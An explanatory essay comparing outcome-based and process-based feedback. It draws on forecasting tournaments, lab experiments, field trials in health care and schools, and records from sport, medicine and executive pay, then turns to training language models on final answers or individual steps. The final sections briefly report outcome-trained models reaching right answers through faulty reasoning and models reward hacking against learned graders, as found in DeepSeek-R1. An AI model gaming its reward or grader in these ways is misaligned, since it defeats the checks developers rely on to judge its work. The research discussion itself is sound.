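On a question with two possible answers, giving the right one a 63% probability earns a Brier score of 0.28, and giving it 59% earns 0.33. The difference is modest but goes against the early view. It was smaller between individual forecasters than between group averages. Individuals held accountable for process had slightly less accurate Brier scores than those held accountable for accuracy alone, with no clear difference on a second measure. Those held accountable for both did about as well as those held accountable for accuracy alone.

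The advantage of outcome accountability took time to appear. Individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on questions early in the season, but the outcome group did better on later ones, a difference that a one-hour experiment would have missed. The researchers suggest that people who answer for results are freer to experiment and find out what works, while people who answer for process keep following the guidelines.

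The process score may also have been a poor target. The researchers chose its activity measures because those measures had predicted accuracy in the previous three years, but a habit that good forecasters adopt on their own may not help people who adopt it to raise their score. In every group, forecasters who reported using the guidelines more often were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the most reason to use them, was less accurate overall. The researchers had anticipated some gaming and didn't tell forecasters exactly which activities counted.

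The two groups also received different feedback. Everyone found out how their questions turned out, but the outcome group received an accuracy score each time, about three times a month, while the process group received a process score once a month. Some of the gap between the groups could therefore come from more frequent or more useful feedback, rather than from what people expected to be judged on.

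The tournament also suited outcome accountability unusually well, because it produced many clear outcomes and the Brier score gave forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs. The outcome group had received the same training in good process as everyone else. The findings therefore support teaching people a method and then judging them by their outcomes, at least where outcomes are this plentiful.

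Process accountability still helped people share knowledge. Readers changed their forecasts 106 times per 1,000 readings of an explanation from the process group, compared with 82 times per 1,000 for the outcome group. These changes improved the reader's forecast 85% of the time, and the average improvement was similar for both groups' explanations. An organization that wants its staff to learn from each other could accept slightly worse individual forecasts, or it could ask for both accuracy and explanations, which gave up little of either.

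### Effort when luck is large

Outcome accountability could also weaken effort if people think that luck matters more than their work. Psychologist Victor Vroom's expectancy theory (1964) implies that people try less hard when effort is less closely connected to measured performance. But in the usual economic model, effort depends on how much pay an extra unit of effort adds, and luck that just adds to or subtracts from pay doesn't change that amount.

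In *The effect of noise in a performance measure on work motivation*, Sloof and van Praag (2010) tested the two predictions. They gave participants 40 minutes to add up sets of three two-digit numbers and paid about 5 cents for each correct answer, on top of a base salary of €9.38. At the end, a pointer on the computer screen determined whether each person gained or lost correct answers, 10 in one group and 180 in the other. Losing 180 answers, about as many as people in a pilot had solved in 40 minutes, cost a participant as much as the entire base salary.

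People in the second group solved significantly more sums. An extra sum earned 5 cents in both groups, but people who might lose €9 could have valued those 5 cents more. Suppose someone values money by its square root. If they are certain to have €18, another euro is worth 0.116 to them. If they are equally likely to have €9 or €27, it is worth 0.129 on average, because it would help them much more if they had only €9. In an earlier experiment by Sloof and van Praag, the amount of noise made no difference to effort, which also contradicts expectancy theory. But Corgnet and Hernán-González also found higher output when there was more noise.

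In Rubin and Sheremeta's experiment, by contrast, a random shock reduced effort. The overseer in that experiment decided on rewards and penalties afterwards, whereas Sloof and van Praag's participants knew exactly how much they would earn for each additional sum they solved. Large amounts of luck may reduce effort only slightly if the rule is fixed in advance and every bit of work still adds to the reward, but they can reduce it much more if the overseer is free to misjudge the agent.

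### Withheld and undeserved rewards

An overseer who rewards results may deny a reward to someone who worked hard or give one to someone who didn't. Severe overseers make the first error more often, and lenient overseers make the second more often. In *Loss averse agents and lenient supervisors in performance appraisal*, Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli (2016) asked which error reduces effort more.

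In the standard model they are equally harmful. Let *α* be the chance that someone who worked hard misses the reward, and *β* the chance that someone who didn't work hard gets it. If the reward is *B*, hard work raises average pay by

(1 − *α*)*B* − *βB* = (1 − *α* − *β*)*B*

so only the total error matters. The earlier job that succeeded 80% of the time with care and 50% without is a lenient case. A severe version with the same total error would reward careful agents 50% of the time and careless ones 20%. It needs the same bonus of 3.33 but is cheaper for the overseer, because careful agents collect the bonus less often.

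Marchegiani and colleagues change the model by assuming that people compare what they get with what they expected to get, and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In a simple version where losses count double, a chance *p* of receiving *B* is worth

*pB* − *p*(1 − *p*)*B*

The second term is the penalty for possible disappointment, which is largest when the chance of reward is 50%. Under the lenient scheme, care makes the reward more certain, which gives the agent another reason to be careful. Under the severe scheme, a careless agent has little chance of reward and a careful one has about a 50% chance, so taking care means risking disappointment.

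| Scheme | Bonus needed, standard agent | Average pay | Bonus needed, loss-averse agent | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lenient** (80% with care, 50% without) | 3.33 | 2.67 | 2.56 | 2.05 |
| **Severe** (50% with care, 20% without) | 3.33 | 1.67 | 4.76 | 2.38 |

With these numbers, loss aversion makes leniency the cheaper way to get careful work.

In Marchegiani and colleagues' experiment, participants first did a task for a piece rate, then said whether they would accept each of three contracts: one without errors, one with severe errors and one with lenient errors. The experimenters drew one contract at random, and those who had accepted it could do the task again under its terms. Severe errors reduced effort significantly more than lenient ones did. Marchegiani and colleagues note that a wish to avoid regret would produce the same pattern, so the experiment doesn't establish that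 loss aversion is the cause.

This gives supervisors a reason to be generous when they are unsure, and many supervisors are generous. Marchegiani and colleagues cite a finding that two thirds of employees typically received one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale. But the argument applies to supervisors who make errors while trying to distinguish good work from bad. If a supervisor gives everyone the top rating, *α* is 0 but *β* is 1, and hard work earns nothing extra.

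### Taking risks for a client

Being judged can affect what people choose as well as how hard they work. In three experiments published in 2023, researchers paired students as clients and advisers. Each adviser chose between a low-risk and a high-risk option for the client, knowing which level of risk the client had preferred in an earlier choice. Both options had the same average payoff, so a good choice was the one the client wanted. The client then rated the adviser from 1 to 7. Advisers met a new client in each of 12 rounds.

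When clients gave no ratings, advisers followed the client's preference 66.7% of the time. This table shows how often they did so when clients did give ratings:

| What the client saw, and what ratings were for | Client saw only their own result | Client also saw other clients' results |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and result; feedback only | 75.7% | 66.0% |
| Choice and result; ratings determined pay | 76.1% | 56.5% |
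| Result only; ratings determined pay | 62.5% | 66.9% |

Advisers followed their clients' wishes more often when they were rated, even though no money depended on the ratings. But this effect disappeared when clients could compare their results with other people's, even though clients could learn nothing about the adviser's choice from those results.

The comparison was most harmful when ratings determined pay and clients could see the choice. Following the client's preference then raised the average rating by only 0.14 points, while an above-average result raised it by 2.64. Advisers whose own taste in risk differed from the client's followed the client's preference only 38.6% of the time. Advisers were more likely to follow a client's preference after receiving ratings that rewarded them for doing so. Some advisers had therefore learned from outcome-biased ratings that the client's wishes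 didn't matter much.

The ratings explain only part of the effect. In the first experiment, seeing other clients' results didn't change how clients rated advisers, but advisers still took more risks when they knew clients would see those results. The researchers ran the first experiment online, after the other two, so the table's columns are safer to compare than its rows. When clients couldn't see the adviser's choice, showing them other people's results made no clear difference.

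### Tolerating early failure

When nobody knows the best choice yet, an overseer may want an agent to try something that will probably fail. The economist Gustavo Manso argued that the best way to encourage this is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success.

Suppose an agent works for two periods. The old method succeeds half the time. A new one is equally likely to be good, succeeding 80% of the time, or bad, succeeding 10% of the time. Its average chance in the first period is therefore 45%, slightly worse than the old method. But an agent who tries it can keep it after a success, when its chance rises to 72%, and go back to the old method after a failure. The chance of success in the second period is then

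0.45 × 0.72 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 60%

so trying the new method yields 1.05 successes on average, compared with 1 from the old method.

Suppose a success is worth 1, and trying a new method takes the agent extra effort equivalent to 0.03. The new method is still worth trying because it gains 0.05. But an agent who receives half the value of every success would gain only 0.025, less than the effort required, and would stay with the old method. If the agent instead received half the value of successes in the second period alone, it would gain 0.05 and try the new one. This contract still rewards outcomes, so the overseer doesn't have to judge whether trying the new method was sensible. However, it gives the agent no immediate reward for doing well in the first period, so the agent may neglect work that teaches nothing useful for later.

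*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested three pay contracts on people running a simulated lemonade stand. Participants could fine-tune the previous manager's strategy or look for a better one by moving the stand and changing the product. SmartCompany, a business news site, reports that 379 people played for 20 periods. Some received a fixed wage, some half of all profits, and some half of the profits from the last ten periods only. Those paid only for the last ten periods innovated more and performed better than either of the other groups.

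The success of the third contract is another reason not to judge every result as it arrives. The contract could also protect agents from the hot stove effect, because a bad first attempt doesn't reduce their pay. Researchers in China and Singapore have registered a *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* that uses the same three contracts and is planned to run from March 2025 to April 2026.

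The participants could trust that the experimenters would pay for the last ten periods. An employee who fails early has to believe that a year later the boss will still be patient and the job will still exist. A boss who promised to tolerate failure may be tempted to replace the employee once the failures come, and a new boss may not feel bound by the promise. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a contract because experimenters assign people at random and keep the terms fixed, but for the same reason they leave out much of what happens in a long working relationship. Employees have years to learn what their boss really rewards and how to manipulate it, they carry their reputations to the next job, and they can leave. Piece rates at Safelite changed who worked there as well as how hard they worked, and a contract that pays nothing for early success might attract patient inventors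 or drive away anyone who needs the money this month.

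## Field trials and records from health care, schools, sport and firms

Researchers have compared choice-based and outcome-based feedback in clinics, schools and shops as well as in laboratories. In a typical trial, they pay some people for inputs, such as giving a drug or finishing an exercise, and others for outputs, such as healthy patients or high test scores. In records of past decisions, rewards were not assigned at random, but chance sometimes determined the outcome so clearly that researchers can check whether an overseer rewarded luck.

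### Maternity care in Karnataka

*Different Strokes for Different Folks?* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2021) tested input and output contracts with private maternity providers in rural Karnataka, India. According to J-PAL's summary, *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India*, input contracts paid providers for care above a baseline, from pregnancy through to postnatal visits. Output contracts paid them for reducing the incidence of three major causes of maternal death below a baseline: postpartum haemorrhage (heavy bleeding after birth), pre-eclampsia and sepsis. These contracts also paid a bonus if none of a provider's newborn patients died.

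Either contract could pay up to about $2,700, slightly more than 15% of a specialist doctor's salary. All the providers, including 44 in a comparison group with no incentive, received official guidelines on good practice. About a year later, the researchers surveyed 2,895 mothers.

| | Input contracts | Output contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 38 | 53 |
| Fall in the rate of heavy bleeding | 8.4 percentage points (23%) | 7.4 percentage points (20%) |
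| Average payment per provider | $252 | $1,033 |

The two contracts reduced bleeding by about the same amount, but the output contracts cost four times as much.

Luck may explain part of the extra cost. The figures imply that about 37% of mothers in the comparison group bled heavily, and the survey reached about 21 mothers per provider. In a sample that small, a provider's measured rate would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, which is more than the whole effect of the contract. Suppose providers are rewarded for each point that their rate in such a sample falls below their true starting rate, and aren't fined if it is higher. A provider who changes nothing would collect the reward for about 4 points on average, and one who improves by 7.4 points would collect it for about 9, so nearly half of the second provider's reward would have been paid without any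 improvement. The difference in cost also depended on the prices the researchers set, so output pay won't always be four times as expensive.

The bonus for newborn survival had the same problem. Newborn deaths did not fall, and providers generally thought deaths after birth depended more on what caregivers did at home. Karnataka's neonatal mortality rate was 25 per 1,000 births, so a provider with that rate and 24 births a year had a 54% chance of earning the bonus without doing anything differently.

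### Should experts get outcome pay?

Raith's model implies that overseers should rely more on outcomes when agents have more specific knowledge, and the trial gives this some support. Under output contracts, heavy bleeding fell by 11 percentage points more among patients of providers with specialist obstetric training than among patients of less qualified providers, while under input contracts qualifications made no difference. According to J-PAL, the better-trained providers on output contracts also seemed more likely to try new ways of delivering care.

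Mohanan and colleagues write cautiously that highly qualified providers "may have performed better" under output contracts. Splitting 53 providers by training leaves small groups. J-PAL also reports that output contracts worked for less conscientious providers but not for more conscientious ones, and for emotionally stable providers but not for anxious ones. With so few providers, each additional split is another chance to find a difference that is due to luck.

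Even if the skill difference is real, it isn't enough to decide how to pay experts. Suppose half of the 53 had the advanced training. An average fall of 7.4 points and a gap of 11 would mean that, under output pay, the trained half had a fall of 12.9 points and the rest 1.9, compared with 8.4 for both under input pay. At the average payment, output pay would cost about $80 per percentage point among the experts, against $30 for input pay, and the experts would probably earn more than the average. Whether the extra 4.5 points are worth about $780 more per provider depends on the value of preventing a haemorrhage, which is presumably high.

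The setting also suited paying for inputs, because medicine already had guidelines for preventing heavy bleeding and the overseer knew what to pay for. An expert's private knowledge should matter more where no such guidelines exist.

An earlier conference abstract, *Input-based versus Output-based Incentive Contracts in Health Care*, reported that input contracts cut heavy bleeding by 28% and that output contracts did not improve health. The researchers suggested that providers respond less when their effort is more likely to go unrewarded. In the published version both contracts work equally well, so the trial no longer offers much support for that explanation.

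### Paying pupils for exercises or for test scores

Hirshleifer (2021), in *Incentives for Effort or Outputs?*, ran a similar comparison in 45 fourth- to sixth-grade classrooms in Mumbai and Pune. All the pupils worked through the same mathematics exercises on tablets and took the same tests. Some earned points for mastering the exercises, some earned points for correct answers on a test at the end of the unit, and some earned nothing. Pupils could spend their points on small rewards, from an eraser to a chess set, worth up to about 200 rupees per unit under either scheme. A few days after the end-of-unit test, pupils took another test for which nobody earned points. Hirshleifer used this second test to measure learning because pupils rewarded for test scores had no special reason to cheat or try harder on it.

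Pupils paid for exercises scored 0.58 standard deviations higher than unpaid pupils. Pupils paid for test results scored 0.24 higher than unpaid pupils, though this difference was not statistically significant in most versions of the analysis. Raising one pupil's score by 0.1 standard deviations cost about $0.32 when pupils were paid for exercises and $0.60 when they were paid for test results. By these figures, paying for exercises cost slightly more per pupil, about $1.86 against $1.44, but raised scores more than twice as much.

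Noise in the test probably wasn't the main reason. A typical test had 16 questions, two on each of eight topics. The score of a pupil who knew 60% of the material would vary with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, depending on which questions came up. But each correct answer earned the same amount, so luck didn't change the average reward for extra study.

Timing seems more important. Pupils paid for exercises watched their points rise as they worked and could spend them during the unit, while those paid for the test had to wait. The trial therefore compared early, frequent rewards with late ones as well as inputs with outputs. Input pay helped present-biased pupils, who put immediate rewards ahead of later ones, by an additional 0.28 standard deviations, though the others also responded strongly. Paying for a short test every week would help to separate the effect of timing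 from the effect of rewarding inputs.

The "input" was also close to an outcome. Pupils had to get eight of their last ten questions right to master an exercise, so just sitting in front of the tablet earned nothing. Hirshleifer acknowledges that mastery could count as an intermediate output. The finding is good evidence for rewarding progress towards a result, but weaker evidence for rewarding effort regardless of what it achieves.

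### Fryer's trials in American schools

Fryer (2011), in *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement*, reports a much larger set of trials, with about 27,000 pupils in 203 schools. In Dallas, second graders earned $2 for each book they read if they passed a short quiz on it. In New York, fourth and seventh graders earned money for their scores on ten tests. Fourth graders got $5 for finishing a test and up to $25 for a perfect score. In Chicago, ninth graders earned money for their grades.

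None of these payments had a clear effect on state test scores. Dallas pupils gained 0.012 standard deviations in reading, while New York's seventh graders lost 0.031. The payments in New York didn't even raise scores on the tests that earned pupils money. In Chicago, grades rose by 0.093 standard deviations, but the evidence for this was weak.

These figures are too imprecise to rule out small effects. The margin of error for Dallas reading runs from a loss of about 0.12 to a gain of about 0.15. Fryer designed the trials to detect effects of 0.15 or more and notes that smaller ones could still repay the cost. Detecting an effect of 0.10 with the same reliability would take about 2.25 times as many schools, or roughly 95 in Dallas instead of 42.

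Dallas pupils who took their exams in English did gain 0.17 standard deviations in reading, while those in bilingual classes may have done worse. This is a reason to test reading payments again with English speakers, but it doesn't show that paying for inputs generally works better than paying for outputs. Fryer randomized schools within each city, so differences between Dallas and New York could come from the pupils' ages, the size of the payments or the cities themselves.

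Fryer (2010), an earlier version of the paper, used trials in more than 250 schools and concluded that paying for inputs raised achievement but paying for outputs did not. The 2011 version covers fewer schools and doesn't draw that conclusion. The first version of the Karnataka study also favoured input pay more strongly than the published one did.

If pupils do respond better to payments for inputs, the reason may be that they don't know how to turn effort into a higher score. Fryer also considered poor self-control, unpredictable results, and the possibility that effort achieves little without other things such as good teaching. Unlike Raith's well-informed agents, pupils who don't know how to study know less than the school about what works. Paying for inputs is a way for the school to pass on that knowledge.

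Fryer and Holden (2012), in *Multitasking, Learning, and Incentives*, modelled an overseer who knows which actions produce results and an agent who has to find out by trying. They tested the model in 50 Houston schools by paying pupils, parents and teachers for specific inputs. They nonetheless present the theory and the trial as a cautionary tale. A school that pays for one input can still draw effort away from others, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

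Rewarding inputs can also leave pupils worse off once the rewards stop. *Unintended consequences of rewards for student attendance* describes a trial in informal schools in Indian slums, where pupils earned a reward for attending a target number of days. Average attendance rose during the scheme. Afterwards, the pupils with the lowest attendance before the scheme attended less often than they would have without it, and their test scores fell. They were also less interested in the material and less confident in their ability. Hirshleifer's trial ran for only two units of about six weeks each, with rewards available throughout, so it couldn't detect such a lasting effect.

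### Shop managers and journalists

An overseer can give feedback on choices without using money. Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang's *Talking About Performance or Paying for It?* reports a trial in 224 shops of a retail chain. Some managers had regular meetings in which they reported what they had done to increase profits, some received a bonus for profits above a threshold, some had both, and some had neither. The meetings raised profits by about 7%, while the bonus had no significant effect. In shops with both, the gain from the meetings disappeared.

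This result fits poorly with the models in which an overseer does best by using information about both choices and outcomes. Those models treat each piece of information as separate, but here the bonus changed what happened in the meetings. IZA, an economics research institute, suggests that managers had worked hard in the meetings to look good to their supervisors, and that bonuses weakened this motive. Combining the two isn't always harmful, since IARPA's forecasters lost little by being held accountable for both accuracy and process. The effect may depend on whether the overseer wants a numerical forecast or a discussion.

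In a more recent trial, *Incentivizing Engagement*, Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned writers at a Kenyan news outlet to earn money per click or per article. Pay per click depends more on luck, because clicks depend on readers and the day's news as well as on the writer. In an earlier draft, *Media and motivation*, Balbuzanov, Gars and Tjernström (2019) reported that pay per click raised total page views by 120% and views per article by 180%. Writers paid per click submitted fewer articles but chose more popular ones.

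If the outlet wants readers, this is a success for outcome-based pay. Writers knew or learned what would attract readers without the outlet having to tell them. But clicks are only a proxy for informing the public, and a newspaper that wants careful reporting on dull subjects could end up with less of it. Writers who depend on clicks also risk earning less in a quiet news week, which might change who wants the job.

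### Goals off the post

Football records offer an unusually clean example of luck. *Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) compared shots that hit the goal frame and went in with shots from similar places that hit it and stayed out. A few centimetres can separate the two. In an article for The Conversation, Gauriot and Page say they collected more than 13,000 such shots, of which 10,679 bounced away. University of Technology Sydney (2019) reports that players who scored this way had performed no better on average than those who didn't.

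Coaches nevertheless gave the lucky scorers significantly more playing time in the next match, and journalists and fans rated them more highly. The effect was larger when the goal was critical to the result and when the player was not yet established. We would expect this if observers mistook the goal for evidence of ability, since they have more to learn about newer players. The finding also fits the laboratory studies of outcome bias, and *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026) found in experiments that people attribute success and failure too much to skill or effort.

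The explanation may be more innocent. A journalist rating a player's match may reasonably count a goal as a contribution, however lucky it was. That wouldn't explain the extra playing time, but a coach might believe that scoring makes a player more confident, or might want the whole squad to know that goals are rewarded with a place in the team. This last reason is the general case for outcome-based feedback, and comparing individual shots can't rule it out. But the policy does harm if a promising player who hits the outside of the post gets fewer chances to show what they can do. The coach may then never discover the mistake, as in the hot stove effect.

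### Coaches after narrow losses

Coaches also react to luck when they judge their own decisions. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, found that professional basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the game was close, the team had been expected to lose, or the cause was outside the team's control. *The Blame Game*, an article by one of the three in Behavioral Scientist, reports that across over 20,000 NBA games, coaches were 17% more likely to change the starting line-up after losing.

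A close loss tells a coach very little. Suppose luck affects the final margin with a standard deviation of 12 points, and the coach is unsure of the team's true strength by about 3 points either way. Losing by one point instead of winning by one should lower the coach's estimate of the team by

2 × 3² / (3² + 12²) = 0.12 points

which is hardly a reason to replace a starter. According to BYU News, Lefgren and colleagues used a model to estimate that hasty changes cost each team about one extra loss per season. Coaches also changed too little after narrow wins, particularly in games they had expected to win easily.

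The Phoenix Suns fired their coach, Earl Watson, after three defeats, according to Behavioral Scientist. A coach who expects to be judged that way may have good reason to make a visible change after a loss, even if leaving the team alone would be better. The club's owners would then be partly responsible for the mistake.

Another possibility is that players try harder because they know they could be dropped if the team loses. Lefgren and colleagues' estimate of the effect of one extra loss would then measure only the harm from carrying out this threat. Comparing what happens after narrow wins and narrow losses would miss the benefit, because players would try harder in every game. As in the hidden-choice models, a penalty that looks pointless afterwards may have influenced behaviour beforehand. But this doesn't explain why coaches would also change strategy after losses caused by things the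 team couldn't control, unless coaches find it hard to make exceptions.

### Doctors after a complication

Manasvini Singh, a health economist, found a similar pattern in childbirth. Singh's article for The Conversation describes records of more than 86,000 deliveries over 21 years at two academic hospitals. If one patient had complications during a vaginal delivery, her doctor was more likely to perform a caesarean on the next patient. Complications during a caesarean made a vaginal delivery more likely next time, by 3.4%. The effect is small for any one patient, but the wrong method can cause serious and lasting harm. UMass Amherst also quotes Singh as warning that switching has no guaranteed benefit.

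The doctor in this comparison learns directly from the outcome, without a supervisor, and seems to give the latest case too much weight. A doctor who has seen complications in 20 of 400 vaginal deliveries should put the risk at about 5%. One more complication raises that to 21 in 401, or 5.2%, which would rarely change the right decision for the next patient.

The doctors may not be making a mistake, because the two patients may have more in common than the records show. A complication might reveal that the ward is short of staff or that equipment isn't working, and either could affect which delivery method is safer an hour later. Li and Colby (2021), in *Physicians’ flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, point out that doctors have to combine a complex and changing set of cues. Complications are also less random than a ball hitting a post. The childbirth evidence for a mistake is therefore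 weaker than the football evidence, though more is at stake in childbirth.

### Executives and the price of oil

Company boards have expert advisers, plenty of data and strong reasons to get pay right. Under the simplest form of the informativeness principle, they would not reward a chief executive for a rise in profits that came from something the executive couldn't affect. *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2001) tested this by separating out the part of a firm's performance that came from observable luck, and found that pay rose as much for a dollar of lucky performance as for a dollar of performance in general.

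Bertrand and Mullainathan attributed executives' pay for luck to "skimming", in which executives gain control over how the board sets their pay and take more when there is more to take. They also found that better-governed firms paid less for luck, as this explanation predicts.

*Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?* (Davis and Hausman, 2018) examined pay at 78 large American oil and gas companies over 24 years and found that a 10% rise in the oil price went with a 2% rise in executive pay. In *As Luck Would Have It*, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Davis and Hausman add that pay responded to the oil price nearly as strongly as to changes in a company's market value in general.

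The best innocent explanation, from Holmström, is that boards want executives to respond to the oil price. But a board can often reward the response without rewarding the price. Suppose a field can produce a million barrels a year at a cost of $50 each. Pumping earns $20 million when the price is $70 and loses $10 million when it is $40, so sensible rivals pump at $70 and shut down at $40. If the board subtracts the rivals' earnings from the executive's, an executive who matches their choices scores zero at either price. One who always pumps scores −$10 million at $40, and one who never pumps scores −$20 million at $70.

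This works because the executive can't change what rivals earn. If the board instead subtracted whatever the firm gained from the price, it would also remove the reward for pumping at the right time. Some firms may have no comparable rivals, so paying for luck isn't always a mistake, but the need to respond to prices justifies less of it than it first seems to.

Guerdon Associates' *Executives in oil companies being paid for luck?* (2019), an article by a pay consultancy, notes that high prices might also mean more work for executives, as production and investment rise, and that Davis and Hausman included statistical controls for this. Boards may also have to match outside offers, which are likely to improve when the whole industry is doing well.

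These explanations are harder to reconcile with Davis and Hausman's finding that pay rises more when oil prices go up than it falls when they go down. If the aim were to make executives respond to prices, their pay would need to reflect the falls as well. Suppose pay goes up 3% whenever the price rises and down 1% whenever it returns to its starting level. After five such cycles, oil costs the same as at the start but pay is 10% higher. Outside offers could explain part of the asymmetry if boards are reluctant to cut pay when the offers stop. The effect was also larger at companies with more insiders on the board, which fits skimming, although those companies may differ in many other ways.

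### What trials and records can each show

In a trial, researchers choose the feedback rule, so they can see how people respond to it. Records seldom show this. They show that coaches favour players who score by luck, but not whether players shoot differently as a result. They also show that boards pay oil executives more when oil prices rise, but not whether the companies would be better run if boards stopped doing so. If paying for outcomes encourages people to make better choices beforehand, it does so for both the lucky and the unlucky, so comparing the two groups afterwards won't detect the benefit.

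Trials usually replace the overseer's judgment with a formula. In Karnataka and Mumbai, nobody could reduce or refuse the payment a contract promised a provider or pupil because of a bad or unlucky result. The input contracts therefore show what choice-based feedback can do when someone measures the choice and pays for it as agreed, but not how a hospital manager would judge the same care after a patient had died. Records from football and basketball include overseers who were free to misjudge and who kept responding to luck despite years of experience and strong reasons to win.

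Most of these trials were also too short to show who would leave, who would apply for the job or how people would learn to manipulate the measure. Records can cover whole careers and enough cases to reveal small effects. Singh found the 3.4% shift across more than 86,000 births, and a trial with 135 providers would almost certainly have missed it.

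## Training AI models on final answers or on single steps

Trials on people rarely change only the feedback. In Mumbai and Pune, for example, pupils paid for test scores also had to wait longer for their rewards. Researchers training AI models can start with two copies of the same model, reward one for its final answers and the other for its steps, and compare the results. Most of this work now uses language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

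### How reward changes a model

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. In *reinforcement learning*, developers have the model attempt many problems, score the attempts, and adjust the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring attempts become more probable. In *policy-gradient* methods, the adjustment after each attempt is proportional to

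(reward − baseline) × (the direction that makes this attempt more probable)

The baseline is usually an estimate of the average reward for that problem. Subtracting it reduces noise without changing what the model learns on average.

Suppose a model is equally likely to use method A, which succeeds 60% of the time, or method B, which succeeds 50% of the time. One internal number controls the choice, and raising it makes A more likely. At even odds, training adjusts this number by +0.5 times the score after the model uses A and by −0.5 times the score after it uses B.

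| Score for success / failure | Average adjustment towards A | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| +11 / +10 | 0.025 | 5.28 |
| +1 / 0 | 0.025 | 0.37 |
| 0 / −1 | 0.025 | 0.33 |
| +0.45 / −0.55 (a baseline of 0.55, subtracted from +1 / 0) | 0.025 | 0.25 |

Adding a constant to every score pushes the model towards A half the time and towards B half the time, so the pushes cancel out on average but add noise. Subtracting the baseline from the +1/0 scores cuts the variance by 55%, so the model needs fewer than half as many attempts to learn just as reliably. This model has to answer, unlike an agent that can decline a task, so criticism alone and praise alone have the same effect on average on what it learns.

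Developers can estimate the baseline by comparing several answers to the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes sampling 16 answers to each question, subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. This removes the luck of getting an easy or a hard question, much as an employer can remove some luck by comparing workers who faced the same conditions. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

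Noisy outcomes are a smaller problem for models than for paid people, because developers don't have to compensate a model for risk. Developers can also give a model a very large number of trials, as long as results come quickly. DeepSeek's main run had 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Each step provided more than three times the 153 outcomes needed to tell a 60% success rate from a 50% one.

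### One reward for many steps

A solution may have dozens of steps, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which ones helped. This is the credit-assignment problem. The simplest approach gives every step the same credit. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), for example, a small model learned to control a robot by writing code. It attempted each of 16 tasks eight times per round, and the training method applied each attempt's score to every token the model wrote, in both its reasoning and its code.

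Suppose a solution has 20 steps, each step is right 95% of the time, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. Then 36% of attempts succeed. A failed attempt contains 1.6 mistakes on average, so when training on final answers penalizes every step of failed attempts, 92% of the penalized steps were right. With enough attempts, training still favors right steps, because they occur more often in successful attempts. But if the solution has 100 steps, about one attempt in 170 succeeds, and 91% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success.

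*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, calls credit assignment the core bottleneck in training language models with reinforcement learning. It argues that the problem gets harder when models browse the web, use tools or debug code over many turns. Of the 56 main methods it covers, 31 deal at least partly with such tasks.

Developers can score only a model's final result, which is called *outcome supervision* and is the AI version of outcome-based feedback. They can also score each step the model takes, a choice-based method called *process supervision*.

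### Two early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school maths. In the outcome version, the model wrote many solutions and was then trained on those that reached the right answer. In the process version, it learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

| | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
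|---|---|---|
| Trained on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Trained on full solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The two versions got almost the same number of answers right, and the outcome version needed only a few tokens of human-provided text per question instead of hundreds. But it more often reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. For example, it correctly answered that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but wrote in an earlier step that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The figures for faulty reasoning are rough, because the people who rated the steps often disagreed.

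Uesato and colleagues also trained a separate model to grade solutions, using only whether the final answer was right. After each step, this grader estimated the chance that the solution would reach the right answer. Its estimates matched human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time, probably because recognizing a sound step was easier than working out the answer. When the researchers used such a grader to reward the outcome-trained model, instead of rewarding final answers directly, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. Training on many outcomes can therefore teach a grader to judge choices, at least in maths, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

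Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) found a clear advantage for process supervision. The study used much harder competition problems and about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. Each trained grader picked the best of many solutions to a problem. The grader trained on steps picked a right answer for 78.2% of the problems. On recent science and maths exams, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

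Those two graders were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer test. They trained smaller graders on identical solutions, using the large grader instead of people to label them. The graders trained on step labels performed best at every amount of data.

Lightman and colleagues think the earlier study found similar accuracy for the two methods because it had far fewer step labels. In their own data, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision pulled ahead as the number of labels grew. The difficulty of the problems probably mattered too, because when most attempts contain a mistake, learning that another one failed adds little unless the feedback also shows where.

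The studies also measured different things. Uesato and colleagues mostly compared models that solve problems, while Lightman and colleagues compared graders that choose among finished solutions and did not use them to train a solver. A grader that chooses well can still be a poor source of rewards, because a model trained against it for long enough may learn to make the mistakes the grader misses.

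### Why DeepSeek dropped step-level rewards

DeepSeek ran into this problem when it tried step-level rewards in large-scale training. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for dropping them. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be unreliable and people can't label enough steps. Finally, a learned grader leads to *reward hacking*, where the model gets high scores in ways the designers didn't want. DeepSeek still found such graders good at ranking finished answers, which fits Lightman and colleagues' results, but decided they weren't worth the extra computation in training.

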